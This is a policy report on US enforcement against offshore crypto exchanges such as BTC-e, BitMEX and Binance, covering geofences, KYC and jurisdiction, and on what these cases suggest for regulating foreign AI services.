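# What US enforcement against offshore crypto exchanges suggests for regulating foreign AI services

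## How a state reaches a service run from abroad

An offshore crypto exchange lets customers in one country trade digital currencies on a platform that a company runs from another. Some of the largest have been based in places such as the Seychelles while taking American customers. From about 2017, US agencies tried to apply American law to these platforms. They demanded that exchanges block American users, restricted the exchanges' access to banks, prosecuted founders and settled with companies. From 2025, they licensed much of what they had banned. Governments that want to regulate AI now face services that can also operate from abroad, so some lessons from crypto may apply.

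The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives a working definition of an offshore provider in *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026). It is a crypto business that exists under the laws of one country and serves clients who live in another, whether or not it has a physical presence anywhere. The same idea works for AI, so in either field an offshore platform is a service whose operator is outside a country where its users live.

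### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law that applies to a person or act. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply that law in a court or tribunal. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, for instance by seizing property or arresting someone. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes this division from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law, and notes that different rules govern each power.

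A state has broad power to prescribe law for conduct abroad. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (American Society of International Law, 2014) lists five grounds for it: territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, a threat to vital state interests, and crimes such as piracy that any state may punish. The useful ground for online services is territory, which the effects doctrine extends to conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. An exchange that takes deposits from Americans easily meets that test, wherever its office is.

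Some marginal cases are disputed. The Restatement (Fourth) requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link qualifies, giving the example of a dollar payment between two foreigners that happens to clear through an American bank. This doubt matters less in practice than in law, because the bank is on American soil and has to obey American orders either way.

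A state has less reach abroad when it enforces its laws than when it makes them. The American Society of International Law calls enforcement "primarily territorial". In its example, the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets inside the United States even if it had no power to make rules for the parties or to try the original case, but it may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if it had both powers. Police may investigate or make an arrest in another country only if that country agrees. In a 1911 Supreme Court opinion, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish someone who causes harm there from outside its borders "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

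The owners of BTC-e, an exchange that operated from 2011 to 2017, concealed where it was, and American lawyers could identify its legal home only as "Cyprus and/or the Seychelles Islands". In July 2017 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, fined the company $110 million for breaking anti-money-laundering law and fined one of its operators, the Russian national Alexander Vinnik, $12 million. It was FinCEN's first action against a money business located abroad, and the bureau held that American rules applied to BTC-e "regardless of its ownership or location".

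Two years later, neither BTC-e nor Vinnik had paid. In *United States of America v. BTC-e* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice sued in federal court in San Francisco to collect $88.6 million from the exchange (less than FinCEN had announced) and $12 million from Vinnik. The department argued in one sentence that the court had power over them because they did business in the district. Customers in the United States had made at least 21,000 bitcoin transactions on BTC-e, worth over $296 million. But Vinnik was in jail in Greece, and a California judgment does not give the government access to a bank account in the Seychelles.

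A seizure and an arrest stopped BTC-e. Law enforcement shut the exchange down in July 2017, at about the time Greek authorities detained its Russian operator, Alexander Vinnik. They detained him at American request, according to the Associated Press article *Russian crypto expert Alexander Vinnik returns to Moscow in Russia-U.S. prisoner swap* (2025). Greece later handed him over, and he pleaded guilty in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked the Greek government for its help in *BTC-e Operator Pleads Guilty To Money Laundering Conspiracy*. In February 2025, before Vinnik was sentenced, the United States sent him home in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American schoolteacher in Russian custody. *U.S. to send cybercriminal Alexander Vinnik to Russia in prisoner swap*, from CBS News, quoted the White House press secretary as saying that Vinnik had forfeited more than $100 million as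 part of the deal. American law covered BTC-e the whole time, but enforcing it effectively depended on Vinnik being in Greece and on Greece cooperating.

FATF concludes that effective enforcement against offshore crypto firms "relies on actions taken by home jurisdictions", meaning the countries where the firms are registered or actually based. Many of those countries are unreliable partners. By April 2025 FATF and its regional bodies had assessed 138 jurisdictions against the crypto standards and found 29% largely compliant, 49% partly compliant and 21% non-compliant. In a survey of Eurasian countries, authorities reported that offshore firms had ignored their requests or dismissed them because no law obliged the firms to answer a foreign agency. Many states don't even claim authority over foreign firms. Of the 80 that require crypto firms to register or hold a licence, only 37 extend the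 requirement to foreign firms that serve their residents.

### The American agencies

Six agencies do most of the work in the cases that matter here.

- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US derivatives markets, where people trade contracts whose value follows the price of something else.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities such as shares and bonds, and its border with the CFTC in crypto turns on whether a token is a security, which Congress was still trying to settle when PYMNTS published *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026).
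- The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and, as with BTC-e, sues to collect other agencies' penalties.
- FinCEN, in full the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, administers the Bank Secrecy Act, under which financial firms must register, keep records and report suspicious transactions.
- The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), also in the Treasury, runs economic sanctions and can block a target's assets.
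- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods and technologies.

### What an exchange sells and what it needs

An exchange earns its money mainly from fees, either by taking a commission for matching a buyer with a seller or by selling from its own stock at a margin. The main product of the offshore exchanges is the perpetual future, a leveraged bet on an asset's price with no expiry date. Leverage increases the exchange's revenue because it usually charges its fee on the whole bet, not just the customer's deposit. If a customer deposits $1,000 and takes a $20,000 position, a 0.05% fee comes to $10, compared with 50 cents on an ordinary $1,000 purchase. A 5% move against the customer wipes out the deposit, and the exchange then closes the position.

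An offshore exchange depends on other people and companies. Customers deposit dollars or rupees, so someone with a bank account has to receive the money. BTC-e told its users to wire money to nominally separate front companies and to withdraw it through third-party dealers. FATF reports that offshore platforms in India take deposits through the national payments system or card networks and send payouts through locally registered crypto firms. A stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency (usually the dollar), lets an exchange handle something close to dollars without a bank of its own, but the exchange then depends on the stablecoin's issuer. It also needs servers, a web address and usually a place in Apple's and Google's app stores, as well as staff, who sooner or later travel abroad.

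Any of these intermediaries is a chokepoint if the service needs it and cannot easily replace it, and the regulator can command it. Britain's financial regulator surveyed 150 crypto firms about upcoming advertising rules, and 24 answered. It later sent more than 60 removal requests to the app stores, which have British offices and a lot to lose. FATF lists such requests as good practice, but the number of requests does not show how many British customers stopped trading.

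Regulators also make demands of the exchange itself, most often that it keep certain people out. A geofence is a technical block on users who appear to be in a given place, usually judged by internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) can defeat a geofence based on internet address by making a user appear to connect from somewhere else. "Know your customer" (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and where they live, typically from an identity document. One issue in the case against the exchange BitMEX was whether a geofence without KYC was legally sufficient.

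Both tools depend on the exchange wanting them to work. OKX, a Seychelles company and one of the world's largest exchanges, officially barred Americans while it courted them. Until November 2022 it let customers trade without completing KYC, and after it began introducing checks, its staff still coached Americans on how to give false information. It pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Strict checks drive customers away, and some customers will pay to avoid them. BTC-e offered worse exchange rates than its law-abiding rivals, and the Justice Department said its users accepted this partly because they got anonymity in return.

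### How an AI service reaches its users

A service built on a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide variety of tasks from writing text to producing images, has a longer physical supply chain than an exchange. The chain starts with specialised chips. One company may design them, a second manufacture them in another country, and a third install them in a data centre somewhere else. The AI developer need not own any of this. It can rent the chips by remote access, which means using them over a network, so a developer in one country can train a model on hardware in another. Whether the data centre's owner must check who is renting the chips is now a separate regulatory question.

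Regulation affects hosted and open-weight AI models very differently. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and people use it over the internet. The provider handles every request and can cut off a user, a country or everybody. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) that anyone can download and, with the necessary hardware, run. Once the parameters are released, the developer cannot shut the model off. A company in the user's own country may host the foreign model on local machines, which makes the service domestic even though the developer is abroad.

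A state can also act through app stores and payment companies. A phone app needs an app store, but people can also reach a hosted model through a web page, and businesses usually connect their software to it directly. The analogy with crypto seems weakest on payment. An exchange cannot operate without moving money, but an AI provider can give its service away for months and treat the cost as advertising or let its investors cover it. A bank's refusal to deal with the provider would therefore hurt it much less.

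The developer, the chips, the data centre, the store and the user may be in five different countries. The data centre is the hardest to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, but the state that controls it may not be the one that wants to regulate the service.

### Incoming service, outgoing supply and resale abroad

"Regulating foreign AI" can mean three different arrangements, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

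In an incoming service, a foreign provider serves domestic users. BTC-e and OKX did this, as does a Chinese company whose chatbot Americans use. The state can write any rules it likes, but it may be unable to reach the provider's staff, servers or money. It then has to act on the domestic businesses the provider needs, such as banks and app stores, or on the users themselves.

In outgoing supply, a domestic company serves foreign users, as when an American AI developer sells access to its hosted model in Asia or an American chip company ships to a data centre in the Gulf. Most of the enforcement problem disappears because the supplier has offices, bank accounts and executives in the home country. Nationality also gives the state a second legal basis for regulating the supplier. The American Society of International Law counts export controls among the rules that apply to US citizens, residents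 and companies wherever they are. The remaining difficulty is that the supplier has to find out who the customer really is, and customers can hide their identity with a VPN or a front company.

In resale abroad, a foreign intermediary buys domestic inputs and passes them on. It might put American chips in a data centre and rent them out by the hour, or open accounts with an American AI provider and sell the access. The state can reach the input but not the reseller, so its main threat is to cut off the supply. That threat is weaker if the reseller can buy something similar elsewhere.

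The crypto cases mostly involve foreign services reaching US customers, while current US controls on AI mostly deal with supply from the US to other countries and resale there. This difference affects what the crypto failures suggest about AI. A geofence at a Seychelles exchange may fail because the exchange wants the customers it is supposed to block. An American AI company may want its foreign customers' money just as much, but it has far more to lose within the regulator's reach.

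### Will AI go offshore as finance did?

In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, argued that AI would slip out from under national rules in the way that dirty money does. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Large jurisdictions such as the United States and the European Union will regulate AI as they feel its effects.
2. The rules will be patchy and quick to change, so that what one country forbids another allows.
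3. An operator can split an AI service into parts and put each part where the law suits it.
4. Some governments will compete to host those parts, because hosting pays.
5. Enough operators will accept the offer to seriously undermine the rules, even if most don't.

Nussbaum concludes that illicit AI will probably be no easier to control than illicit finance, which is to say not very controllable.

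The argument depends mostly on the claim about splitting a service across countries. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with machine-written falsehoods. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm, on data from a country with weak privacy law, in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. This kind of evasion is quite plausible, and BTC-e's arrangements were fairly similar. But the customer is a political party in the country where the election takes place, and that country's police can investigate it without Bermuda's cooperation. The arrangement therefore protects the seller much better than the buyer, and it still depends on the Brazilian authorities not acting against the data centre.

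Governments compete to attract businesses by offering lax rules. Nussbaum points to Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's ocean-going ships under such rules, and to American states such as Delaware and South Dakota, which do something similar for companies and trusts. A ship with a Liberian flag still has to dock, however, and the country that owns the harbour can inspect it there. Software is harder to track than a ship, so an AI service might escape regulation more easily, but that depends on whether it also needs something within the regulating country's reach.

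Nigeria's experience with crypto gives the prediction some support. Between 2021 and 2023 the country in effect barred its banks from dealing with crypto firms, and FATF found that this suppressed regulated business and pushed users towards offshore platforms. Nigeria has since moved to licensing.

Nussbaum concedes the objection that large AI firms have little reason to move offshore. In 2023 the most effective AI systems were large and expensive, and the firms that ran them had much to lose, legally and in reputation. Firms like that don't usually move to places like Guernsey. When Italy's regulators raised questions about ChatGPT, OpenAI temporarily cut off access there, as a company that expects to be around for a long time would. Nussbaum answers that models will shrink, get cheaper and spread to smaller and less careful operators. That is a forecast about technology, and the analogy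 with finance can't establish it. The forecast is also much more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, than for a hosted model that needs a whole data centre and has to satisfy a few million customers.

Nussbaum expects governments to respond by deputising large technology companies to police the system, much as they deputised banks against money laundering, but admits that the effort "may not work very well". Deputising works only on companies that a government can command, so it suits services supplied abroad by domestic companies much better than it suits foreign services coming in that no longer rely on such companies.

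## BitMEX: blocking users by location without checking who they are

BitMEX, which became one of the largest crypto derivatives exchanges in the world, announced in 2015 that it was withdrawing from the United States. It blocked customers with American internet addresses but asked very few customers for identity documents. Thousands of Americans kept trading there for years with the managers' knowledge. In October 2020 the CFTC sued the company, and federal prosecutors announced charges against its founders on the same day. Other offshore exchanges could infer from the settlement that followed that blocking internet addresses was probably not enough.

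### A Seychelles company run from San Francisco

Two Americans, Arthur Hayes and Samuel Reed, and a Briton, Benjamin Delo, opened BitMEX for trading in November 2014. They owned it through HDR Global Trading Limited, which they had incorporated in the Seychelles. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020), the CFTC alleged that the company had never had operations or employees there. About half of BitMEX's staff worked in the United States, including at least 56 people in San Francisco and nine in New York. Reed worked mainly from Milwaukee and Boston. Hayes lived in Hong Kong but owned American property, and held his stake through a Delaware company with American bank accounts. BTC-e's owners had hidden where they were, whereas BitMEX had a San Francisco office and applied for an American trademark.

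Hayes told investors in March 2015 that currency exchanges in the Seychelles needed no financial licence if they did all their business offshore. He added that handling only bitcoin would help to shield BitMEX from regulation. The bitcoin argument had some merit. BTC-e had needed front companies to receive its customers' dollars, but BitMEX took deposits and paid withdrawals in bitcoin, so it needed no bank to deal with its customers. It still needed banks for its own expenses. When the company eventually pleaded guilty, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said BitMEX had lied to a bank about a subsidiary's purpose so that it could move millions of dollars through the US financial system (*Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Pleads Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Offense*).

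BitMEX's main product was a perpetual future on bitcoin, launched in May 2016. It accounted for more than two trillion of the 2.5 trillion contracts customers had traded by February 2020. Customers could trade with leverage of up to 100 to 1. They needed an email address, a password and some bitcoin to open an account, and BitMEX advertised that signing up took less than 30 seconds. Before the launch, Hayes had written to Delo that they would require "just valid email address until we feel significant pressure to do otherwise".

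### How an internet-address block works

Any device that connects to a website sends an internet protocol (IP) address, a number the site uses to send its reply. Network operators hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to countries. A geofence looks up each visitor's address and refuses visitors whose address the database places in a forbidden country. The lookup costs the site little, is almost instant, and requires nothing from the customer.

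An IP address shows at most where a connection enters the public internet. With a VPN, that place is the VPN company's server. Tor, a free network that relays traffic through several computers in turn, hides the customer in much the same way. Even an accurate address cannot show who a customer is or where they live, so the block lets through an American on holiday in Mexico and stops a French tourist in New York.

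Blocking by location can wrongly exclude foreign users as well as wrongly admit American ones. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2021) records that in October 2018 BitMEX found over 800 accounts opened by users in China that were logging in from American IP addresses. Some of these users may have moved to America. Others may have picked an American VPN server, in which case a stricter geofence would have shut out customers the CFTC had no interest in.

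KYC checks add information that an IP address doesn't provide and a VPN doesn't change, such as the details on a customer's passport. American rules require a futures broker to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and government identification number before opening an account, and then to verify them within a reasonable time.

### A block that its owners undermined

BitMEX introduced its address check after September 2015, when the CFTC made clear in cases against other firms that bitcoin was a commodity and therefore under its jurisdiction. This meant that an exchange offering bitcoin futures to Americans would have to register and run KYC checks. Until then, BitMEX had accepted customers from everywhere except New York State, which it had stopped serving a month earlier.

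According to the *Sealed Indictment* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, BitMEX ran the check only once for each customer. Anyone who passed from a foreign address could afterwards trade from an American one, so a customer in the US needed a VPN for a few minutes at most. BitMEX took no steps against VPNs, and until about 2016 it ran a copy of its site on Tor. Until the autumn of 2018, its internal rule against access from certain restricted countries exempted only American addresses. In December 2018 an employee wrote to the founders that "at some point we should start discussing vpn detection".

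Staff also overrode the block by hand. Delo changed the recorded location of a prominent American customer to Canada and told a colleague that the man was "famous in Bitcoin". The CFTC said this customer had brought in 1,336 other accounts. BitMEX's support desk told another American that he could not trade as an individual but could set up a foreign company and open an account in its name. Executives gave American trading firms the same advice, and Binance later took a similar approach with its large US customers. This workaround would pass many ordinary KYC checks because the company really is foreign, so an exchange has to ask who controls the company.

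Americans also recruited other Americans for BitMEX, which paid commission to "affiliates" who brought in customers. By July 2018 it had paid at least 1,100 affiliates in the United States. One of them, whom Hayes dealt with personally, openly told Americans to sign up through a VPN and earned about 43 bitcoin in commission.

The founders could see that BitMEX had American customers. Monthly internal reports broke down trading revenue by country, and every report from November 2017 to July 2018 showed customers in the US. When an employee included American traders in a set of statistics in December 2017, a founder replied that BitMEX had no such traders and asked for the figures to be removed. Meanwhile, support staff deleted the accounts of customers from restricted countries after those customers had withdrawn their money, which destroyed the best evidence of how many there had been.

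Delo's lawyer gave the court a more sympathetic account, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on US Compliance Charge*. He conceded a "criminal compliance failure" but denied that the founders had designed BitMEX to get around American law, and he said Delo had personally banned hundreds of users with American connections. Both accounts could be true. Delo could have banned hundreds of users while leaving thousands alone, and any bans would show that BitMEX could identify at least some of its American users.

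The case is therefore weak evidence about geofences in general. It shows that an IP address check fails when the operator runs it only once per user, makes exceptions and earns money from the people it lets through. A careful IP address check, even without KYC, would have kept out more people, but the BitMEX record doesn't show how many more.

### How many Americans used it

Nobody knows exactly how many of BitMEX's customers were American, because BitMEX never asked most of them who they were. The CFTC counted at least 85,000 accounts with a "U.S. nexus". FinCEN put the total number of accounts at more than 1.3 million, which would make the American share about 6.5%. BitMEX's identity-checking contractor reported that American documents made up 4.3% of its verifications in September 2018, 8% in October and 5.1% in November. These shares are probably too low, since Americans evading the ban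 were unlikely to submit American documents. When the company was sentenced, a government expert estimated that roughly 11% of users were American and that total revenue was over $1.3 billion, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

FinCEN also cites 43,422 accounts that BitMEX found in an October 2018 search. That number includes accounts from sanctioned countries such as Iran and accounts with Quebec addresses, so it is not a count of Americans.

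BitMEX customers traded contracts worth more than a trillion dollars and paid over $1 billion in fees. The CFTC attributed more than $11 billion in deposits to the 85,000 American-linked accounts, while FinCEN gave the same figure for the whole platform. FinCEN's version is easier to believe, because the CFTC's would mean that about one account in fifteen supplied nearly all the money.

### Charges in 2020 and a settlement in 2021

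The CFTC filed its civil suit on October 1, 2020 against five BitMEX companies and the three founders. It accused them of running an unregistered exchange and failing to check customers. On the same day, prosecutors in New York announced criminal charges against the founders and Gregory Dwyer, BitMEX's first employee and later its head of business development, for violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to violate it. Each charge carried a maximum of five years in prison. The FBI arrested Reed in Massachusetts that morning. The other three were "at large", according to *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

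The companies settled with FinCEN and the CFTC in August 2021. Each agency announced a $100 million penalty, but the two overlapped, so the total was $100 million. According to FinCEN's announcement, reprinted by Markets Media, BitMEX would pay $80 million immediately, and the agencies would suspend the other $20 million until outside consultants had finished their reviews. One consultant would search past transactions for suspicious activity that BitMEX should have reported. Another would test whether the new controls kept Americans out, including those who traded indirectly, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *FinCEN and CFTC Announce $100 Million in Regulatory Settlements* (2021).

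By then, BitMEX had certified to the CFTC that it had verified every active user and had blocked all Americans and all unverified users from trading or withdrawing money. It had also closed its American operations, apart from a few technical and security staff. The CFTC reported these measures in *Federal Court Orders BitMEX to Pay $100 Million* (2021), where it also thanked regulators in Hong Kong, Bermuda and the Seychelles for their help.

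The ban on withdrawals probably did more than any improvement to the geofence could have. A customer who failed a location check could try again with a different VPN server, but had to produce a passport to withdraw any bitcoin on deposit. Few online services hold user property worth as much.

In its announcement, the CFTC did not report how many Americans the new checks removed or where they went. Instead, it measured the outcome by a certificate from the company, subject to a consultant's review. Even a precise count would have been hard to interpret, because BitMEX had not known how many Americans it started with, and any who moved to another offshore exchange would still have been in the offshore market.

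### What charging the founders added

BitMEX's founders could less easily avoid US enforcement than the company could, since a Seychelles company can move its staff, replace its directors and leave a judgment unpaid. Reed lived in Massachusetts. Hayes was an American citizen with property in the US, and he would have had to stay out of his own country to remain out of reach. Hayes and Delo pleaded guilty in New York in February 2022, and Reed did so in March.

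The companies had settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the agencies' findings, but Hayes and Delo pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to set up an anti-money-laundering programme. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* that both had known the 2015 withdrawal was "a sham". Prosecutors relied on the individual pleas in their case against the company, which pleaded guilty to the same offence in July 2024.

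It is harder to show that the charges changed how the exchange worked. In August 2020, two months before anyone was charged, BitMEX announced that it would introduce KYC. The CFTC was already investigating by then, and had questioned Reed under oath in January 2019. The civil and criminal cases later became public on the same day, so their effects can't be separated. Judging by these dates, the investigation seems to have started the change, and the prospect of prison probably helped to finish it.

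The sentences were light. The Block's *BitMEX founder Arthur Hayes avoids jail time* reports that prosecutors asked for more than the 6 to 12 months in prison that the federal guidelines recommended for Hayes. The judge, John Koeltl, gave him two years' probation, including six months at home. Delo received 30 months' probation, Reed 18 months and Dwyer a year. The founders also agreed to pay $10 million each, which seems to have been a civil penalty, because the official record of their criminal sentences shows no fines.

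In January 2025, Koeltl sentenced the company to a $100 million fine and two years' probation. Prosecutors had wanted more than $400 million. The company's lawyers argued that the government was pursuing it only because the individual sentences had been too low, and Koeltl remarked at one hearing that he could not impose home confinement on a corporation, according to the court reporting site Inner City Press.

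President Trump pardoned the company and all four men on March 27, 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*, 2025). BitMEX said it had not yet paid the fine, and The Intercept (2025) calculated that the pardon came hours before the deadline. The company also said it still barred US citizens.

A pardon covers crimes, so the civil penalties survived. They came to $130 million for the company and its founders together, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Making Sense of BitMEX's $100 Million AML Penalty*. If American users brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, the government expert's figures imply that BitMEX earned about $143 million from them. On that estimate, the authorities took back roughly what BitMEX had earned from Americans, some years later. That is a fairly weak deterrent to a similar company. No founder could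 treat the risk from personal criminal charges as a business expense, but the pardons have made that risk look smaller.

### The standard that emerged

BitMEX's settlement did not formally ban geofences based on internet addresses. But Giancarlo, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *CFTC Pushes Enforcement on Overseas Crypto Platform*, read it as a strong hint that the CFTC expected a robust KYC programme even from an overseas exchange that had no intention of serving Americans. The paper was written by lawyers, including J. Christopher Giancarlo, who had chaired the CFTC until 2019. KYC is one of the duties that such an exchange hopes to avoid by staying out of the American market, but it has to know who its customers are before it can show that none of them is American.

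OFAC was reaching a similar position through sanctions law. Unlike BitMEX, the companies in its cases were American, and the customers they should have refused were in places such as Iran and Cuba. OFAC can also penalise a company that did not mean to break the rules, so its cases are more informative about ordinary carelessness than BitMEX's is.

BitGo, a Californian company that stores customers' crypto, settled for about $99,000 in December 2020. It had recorded customers' IP addresses to protect their accounts from intruders but never compared the addresses with the list of sanctioned countries. BitPay, a payment processor in Atlanta, settled for about $507,000 two months later. It had screened the merchants who hired it but ignored location data about their customers. Both companies could have run the missing checks on data they already had.

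In October 2021, OFAC published industry guidance that recommended blocking IP addresses in sanctioned places and described ways to catch people who disguise theirs. A company can compare addresses with lists of known VPN servers, or look for logins too far apart to be possible, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. The exchange Kraken settled for about $362,000 in November 2022 because it had checked customers' locations when they opened accounts but not when they later traded. BitMEX's address check had the same gap, although Kraken, unlike BitMEX, had not built its business on that gap.

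The CFTC went further in September 2023, when it imposed a $250,000 penalty on Opyn, a Californian developer of software for trading crypto derivatives. Opyn had blocked American internet addresses but had no other effective check. The CFTC judged the block by its result and found that it was not enough to keep Americans out.

All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court has ruled after a contested trial on how effective a geofence must be. Together, the cases still suggest a ranking of checks from easiest to hardest to evade.

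| Check | What it establishes | What gets past it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the terms of service | The customer agreed to a rule | Ignoring the rule | None of these companies faced penalties for this alone |
| Address check at sign-up | Apparent location on one occasion | A VPN for a few minutes | BitGo, which had the addresses but did not screen them |
| Address check at every login and trade | Apparent location over time | A VPN left on | BitMEX, Kraken |
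| VPN detection and comparison with other customer data | Signs that the apparent location is false | VPN servers that are not on any list | BitMEX; BitPay did not use the data it had |
| Verified identity and residence | Who the customer is and where they live | False or borrowed documents | BitMEX until its reforms |
| Verified control of company accounts | Who is behind a foreign company | A stand-in who poses as the owner | BitMEX, for its American trading firms |

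Staff can sabotage any of these checks, as OKX staff did. BitMEX's geofence depended on its owners wanting it to work, and they had little reason to want that until American authorities could reach them personally.

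## Binance: guilty plea, monitors and what followed

Binance opened in July 2017, the month in which American authorities shut down BTC-e, and within a year it was the largest crypto exchange in the world. It had no declared headquarters. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen living in the United Arab Emirates, owned it through dozens of companies in the Cayman Islands, Ireland and elsewhere. For years, Binance claimed to block Americans while its staff helped the most valuable American customers stay. In November 2023, Zhao flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to a federal crime. The company also pleaded guilty, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept American supervisors.

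### How the largest customers stayed

For its first two years Binance did nothing to keep Americans out. In June 2019 it announced that it could no longer serve them, and in September it launched Binance.US, a separate exchange with fewer tokens and no derivatives. Americans were supposed to leave the main site, Binance.com, but monthly reports to Zhao showed that they still made up 19.9% of customers in January 2020 and 17.8% in June, according to the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023). Visitors to the main site from American IP addresses now saw a pop-up that asked them to click a button saying they were not American. Customers who withdrew less than two bitcoin a day still needed no identity documents.

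Binance took much more trouble over its "VIP" customers, who traded in large volumes and included many professional trading firms. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), senior managers held a series of meetings in the summer of 2019 about how to keep the American ones. If a firm had already submitted American documents, staff would privately ask it for new ones in the name of a foreign company. If only a firm's IP address showed that it was American, staff would encourage it to use a VPN. If the customer missed the hint, staff had a script for saying outright that the address was the only obstacle. Binance began with its 22 most active American VIPs, and a manager assured Zhao that there would be no work-order record.

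By October 2020 Binance had a written policy for this, "VIP Handling". Staff moved the customer's fee level, withdrawal limits and referral bonuses to the new account, so only the account holder's name changed. One New York trading firm used a shell company in Jersey. When a broker's lawyer complained that Binance's form would not accept the United States as the country of a director's passport, an employee suggested choosing another country, such as the Cayman Islands.

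Another firm changed its registration three times and, when Binance's checks improved, became the client of a broker that already had an account. Binance let such brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for their clients without checking who the clients were. Of about 50 brokers that FinCEN examined in detail, 22 appeared to place no restrictions on Americans.

Managers also hid the results. On Zhao's instructions, staff replaced "U.S." with "UNKWN" in the customer database. The next monthly report listed no American customers, and the share listed as coming from an unknown country was about the same as the earlier American share.

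Binance's managers knew about the earlier cases, and the BitMEX prosecution evidently worried them, but not enough to make them give up a big customer. A contractor had briefed the chief compliance officer on BTC-e soon after its closure. In October 2020, the month the BitMEX charges became public, an employee asked the officer to excuse a large American trading firm from showing its owner's passport. He replied that BitMEX had made management more cautious, asked whether the business team still wanted the firm, and approved the exception that day. The firm kept trading until Binance settled its own case.

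Binance.US was also meant to shield the main exchange from regulators. In late 2018, Binance's managers received two presentations proposing an American company that would protect the main exchange by attracting regulators' attention and accepting nominal fines. They sent the person who proposed it a message rejecting the plan, but FinCEN concluded that they had followed much of it anyway. After the launch, the compliance officer wrote to the finance chief that regulators could now use Binance.US to punish the main exchange's past conduct. The finance chief replied that this had been one of its purposes. Binance.US also ran on Binance's software, and Zhao and an associate held two of its three board seats.

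Binance admitted in its plea that it had helped VIPs open accounts for offshore entities. It neither admitted nor denied the parts of FinCEN's version of events that went beyond the plea.

### Why a few traders mattered so much

An exchange needs someone to take the other side of each trade. Firms called market makers do this by constantly posting prices at which they will buy and sell. These offers provide most of an exchange's liquidity, which is how easily customers can trade without moving the price. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a bitcoin for $9,999 and sell one for $10,001. A customer who buys and immediately sells loses $2, plus fees. If the market maker leaves and the next best offers are $9,990 and $10,010, the customer loses $20, plus fees, and may go to another exchange. Each customer who leaves makes trading a little worse for the rest.

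In 2019, VIPs produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of Binance's trading revenue. American VIPs at times brought in 15% to 20% of all its fees, and in October 2020 a single one accounted for 12% of all trading. Removing that customer would probably have cost Binance more than the customer's own fees, because others came partly for the liquidity that the customer's trading provided. In a September 2019 chat reported by The Record, Zhao wrote that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked Americans from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

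American liquidity also caused Binance's sanctions problem. Its software matched orders by price and time alone, so American market makers would eventually trade with customers in Iran. OFAC (2023) counted 1.67 million trades between Americans and people in sanctioned places or on sanctions lists. These trades made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's volume and earned it perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Binance could have prevented them by removing either group, but it would first have had to identify its customers.

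### The $4.3 billion

The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to causing violations of the sanctions on Iran. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) divides what it owed into three amounts:

- $1,612,031,763 in forfeiture for the fees it had collected from American users
- $898,618,825 in forfeiture for trades between Americans and people living in Iran
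- $1,805,475,575 as a criminal fine

The Iranian amount is the full value of the trades, so it is thousands of times what Binance earned from them. The fine was 20% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. Binance got only partial credit for cooperating because it had been slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of executives discussing American law, according to the prosecutors' announcement, which the IRS republished as *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

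Three regulators announced their own settlements with Binance on the same day. These settlements and the criminal penalty add up to more than $11 billion, but more than one agency counted much of that money.

| Agency | Announced | Credited or suspended | Left to pay that agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | $2.47 billion credited, $150 million suspended | $780 million |
| OFAC | $968.6 million | $898.6 million credited | $70 million |
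| CFTC | $2.7 billion, half of it the return of gains | $1.85 billion credited | $850 million |

The last column adds up to $1.7 billion, close to the $1.8 billion or so that the Justice Department agreed to credit towards the other settlements, so most of the criminal fine in effect went to the regulators. Binance had 15 months after sentencing to pay the fine and could use new revenue to do it.

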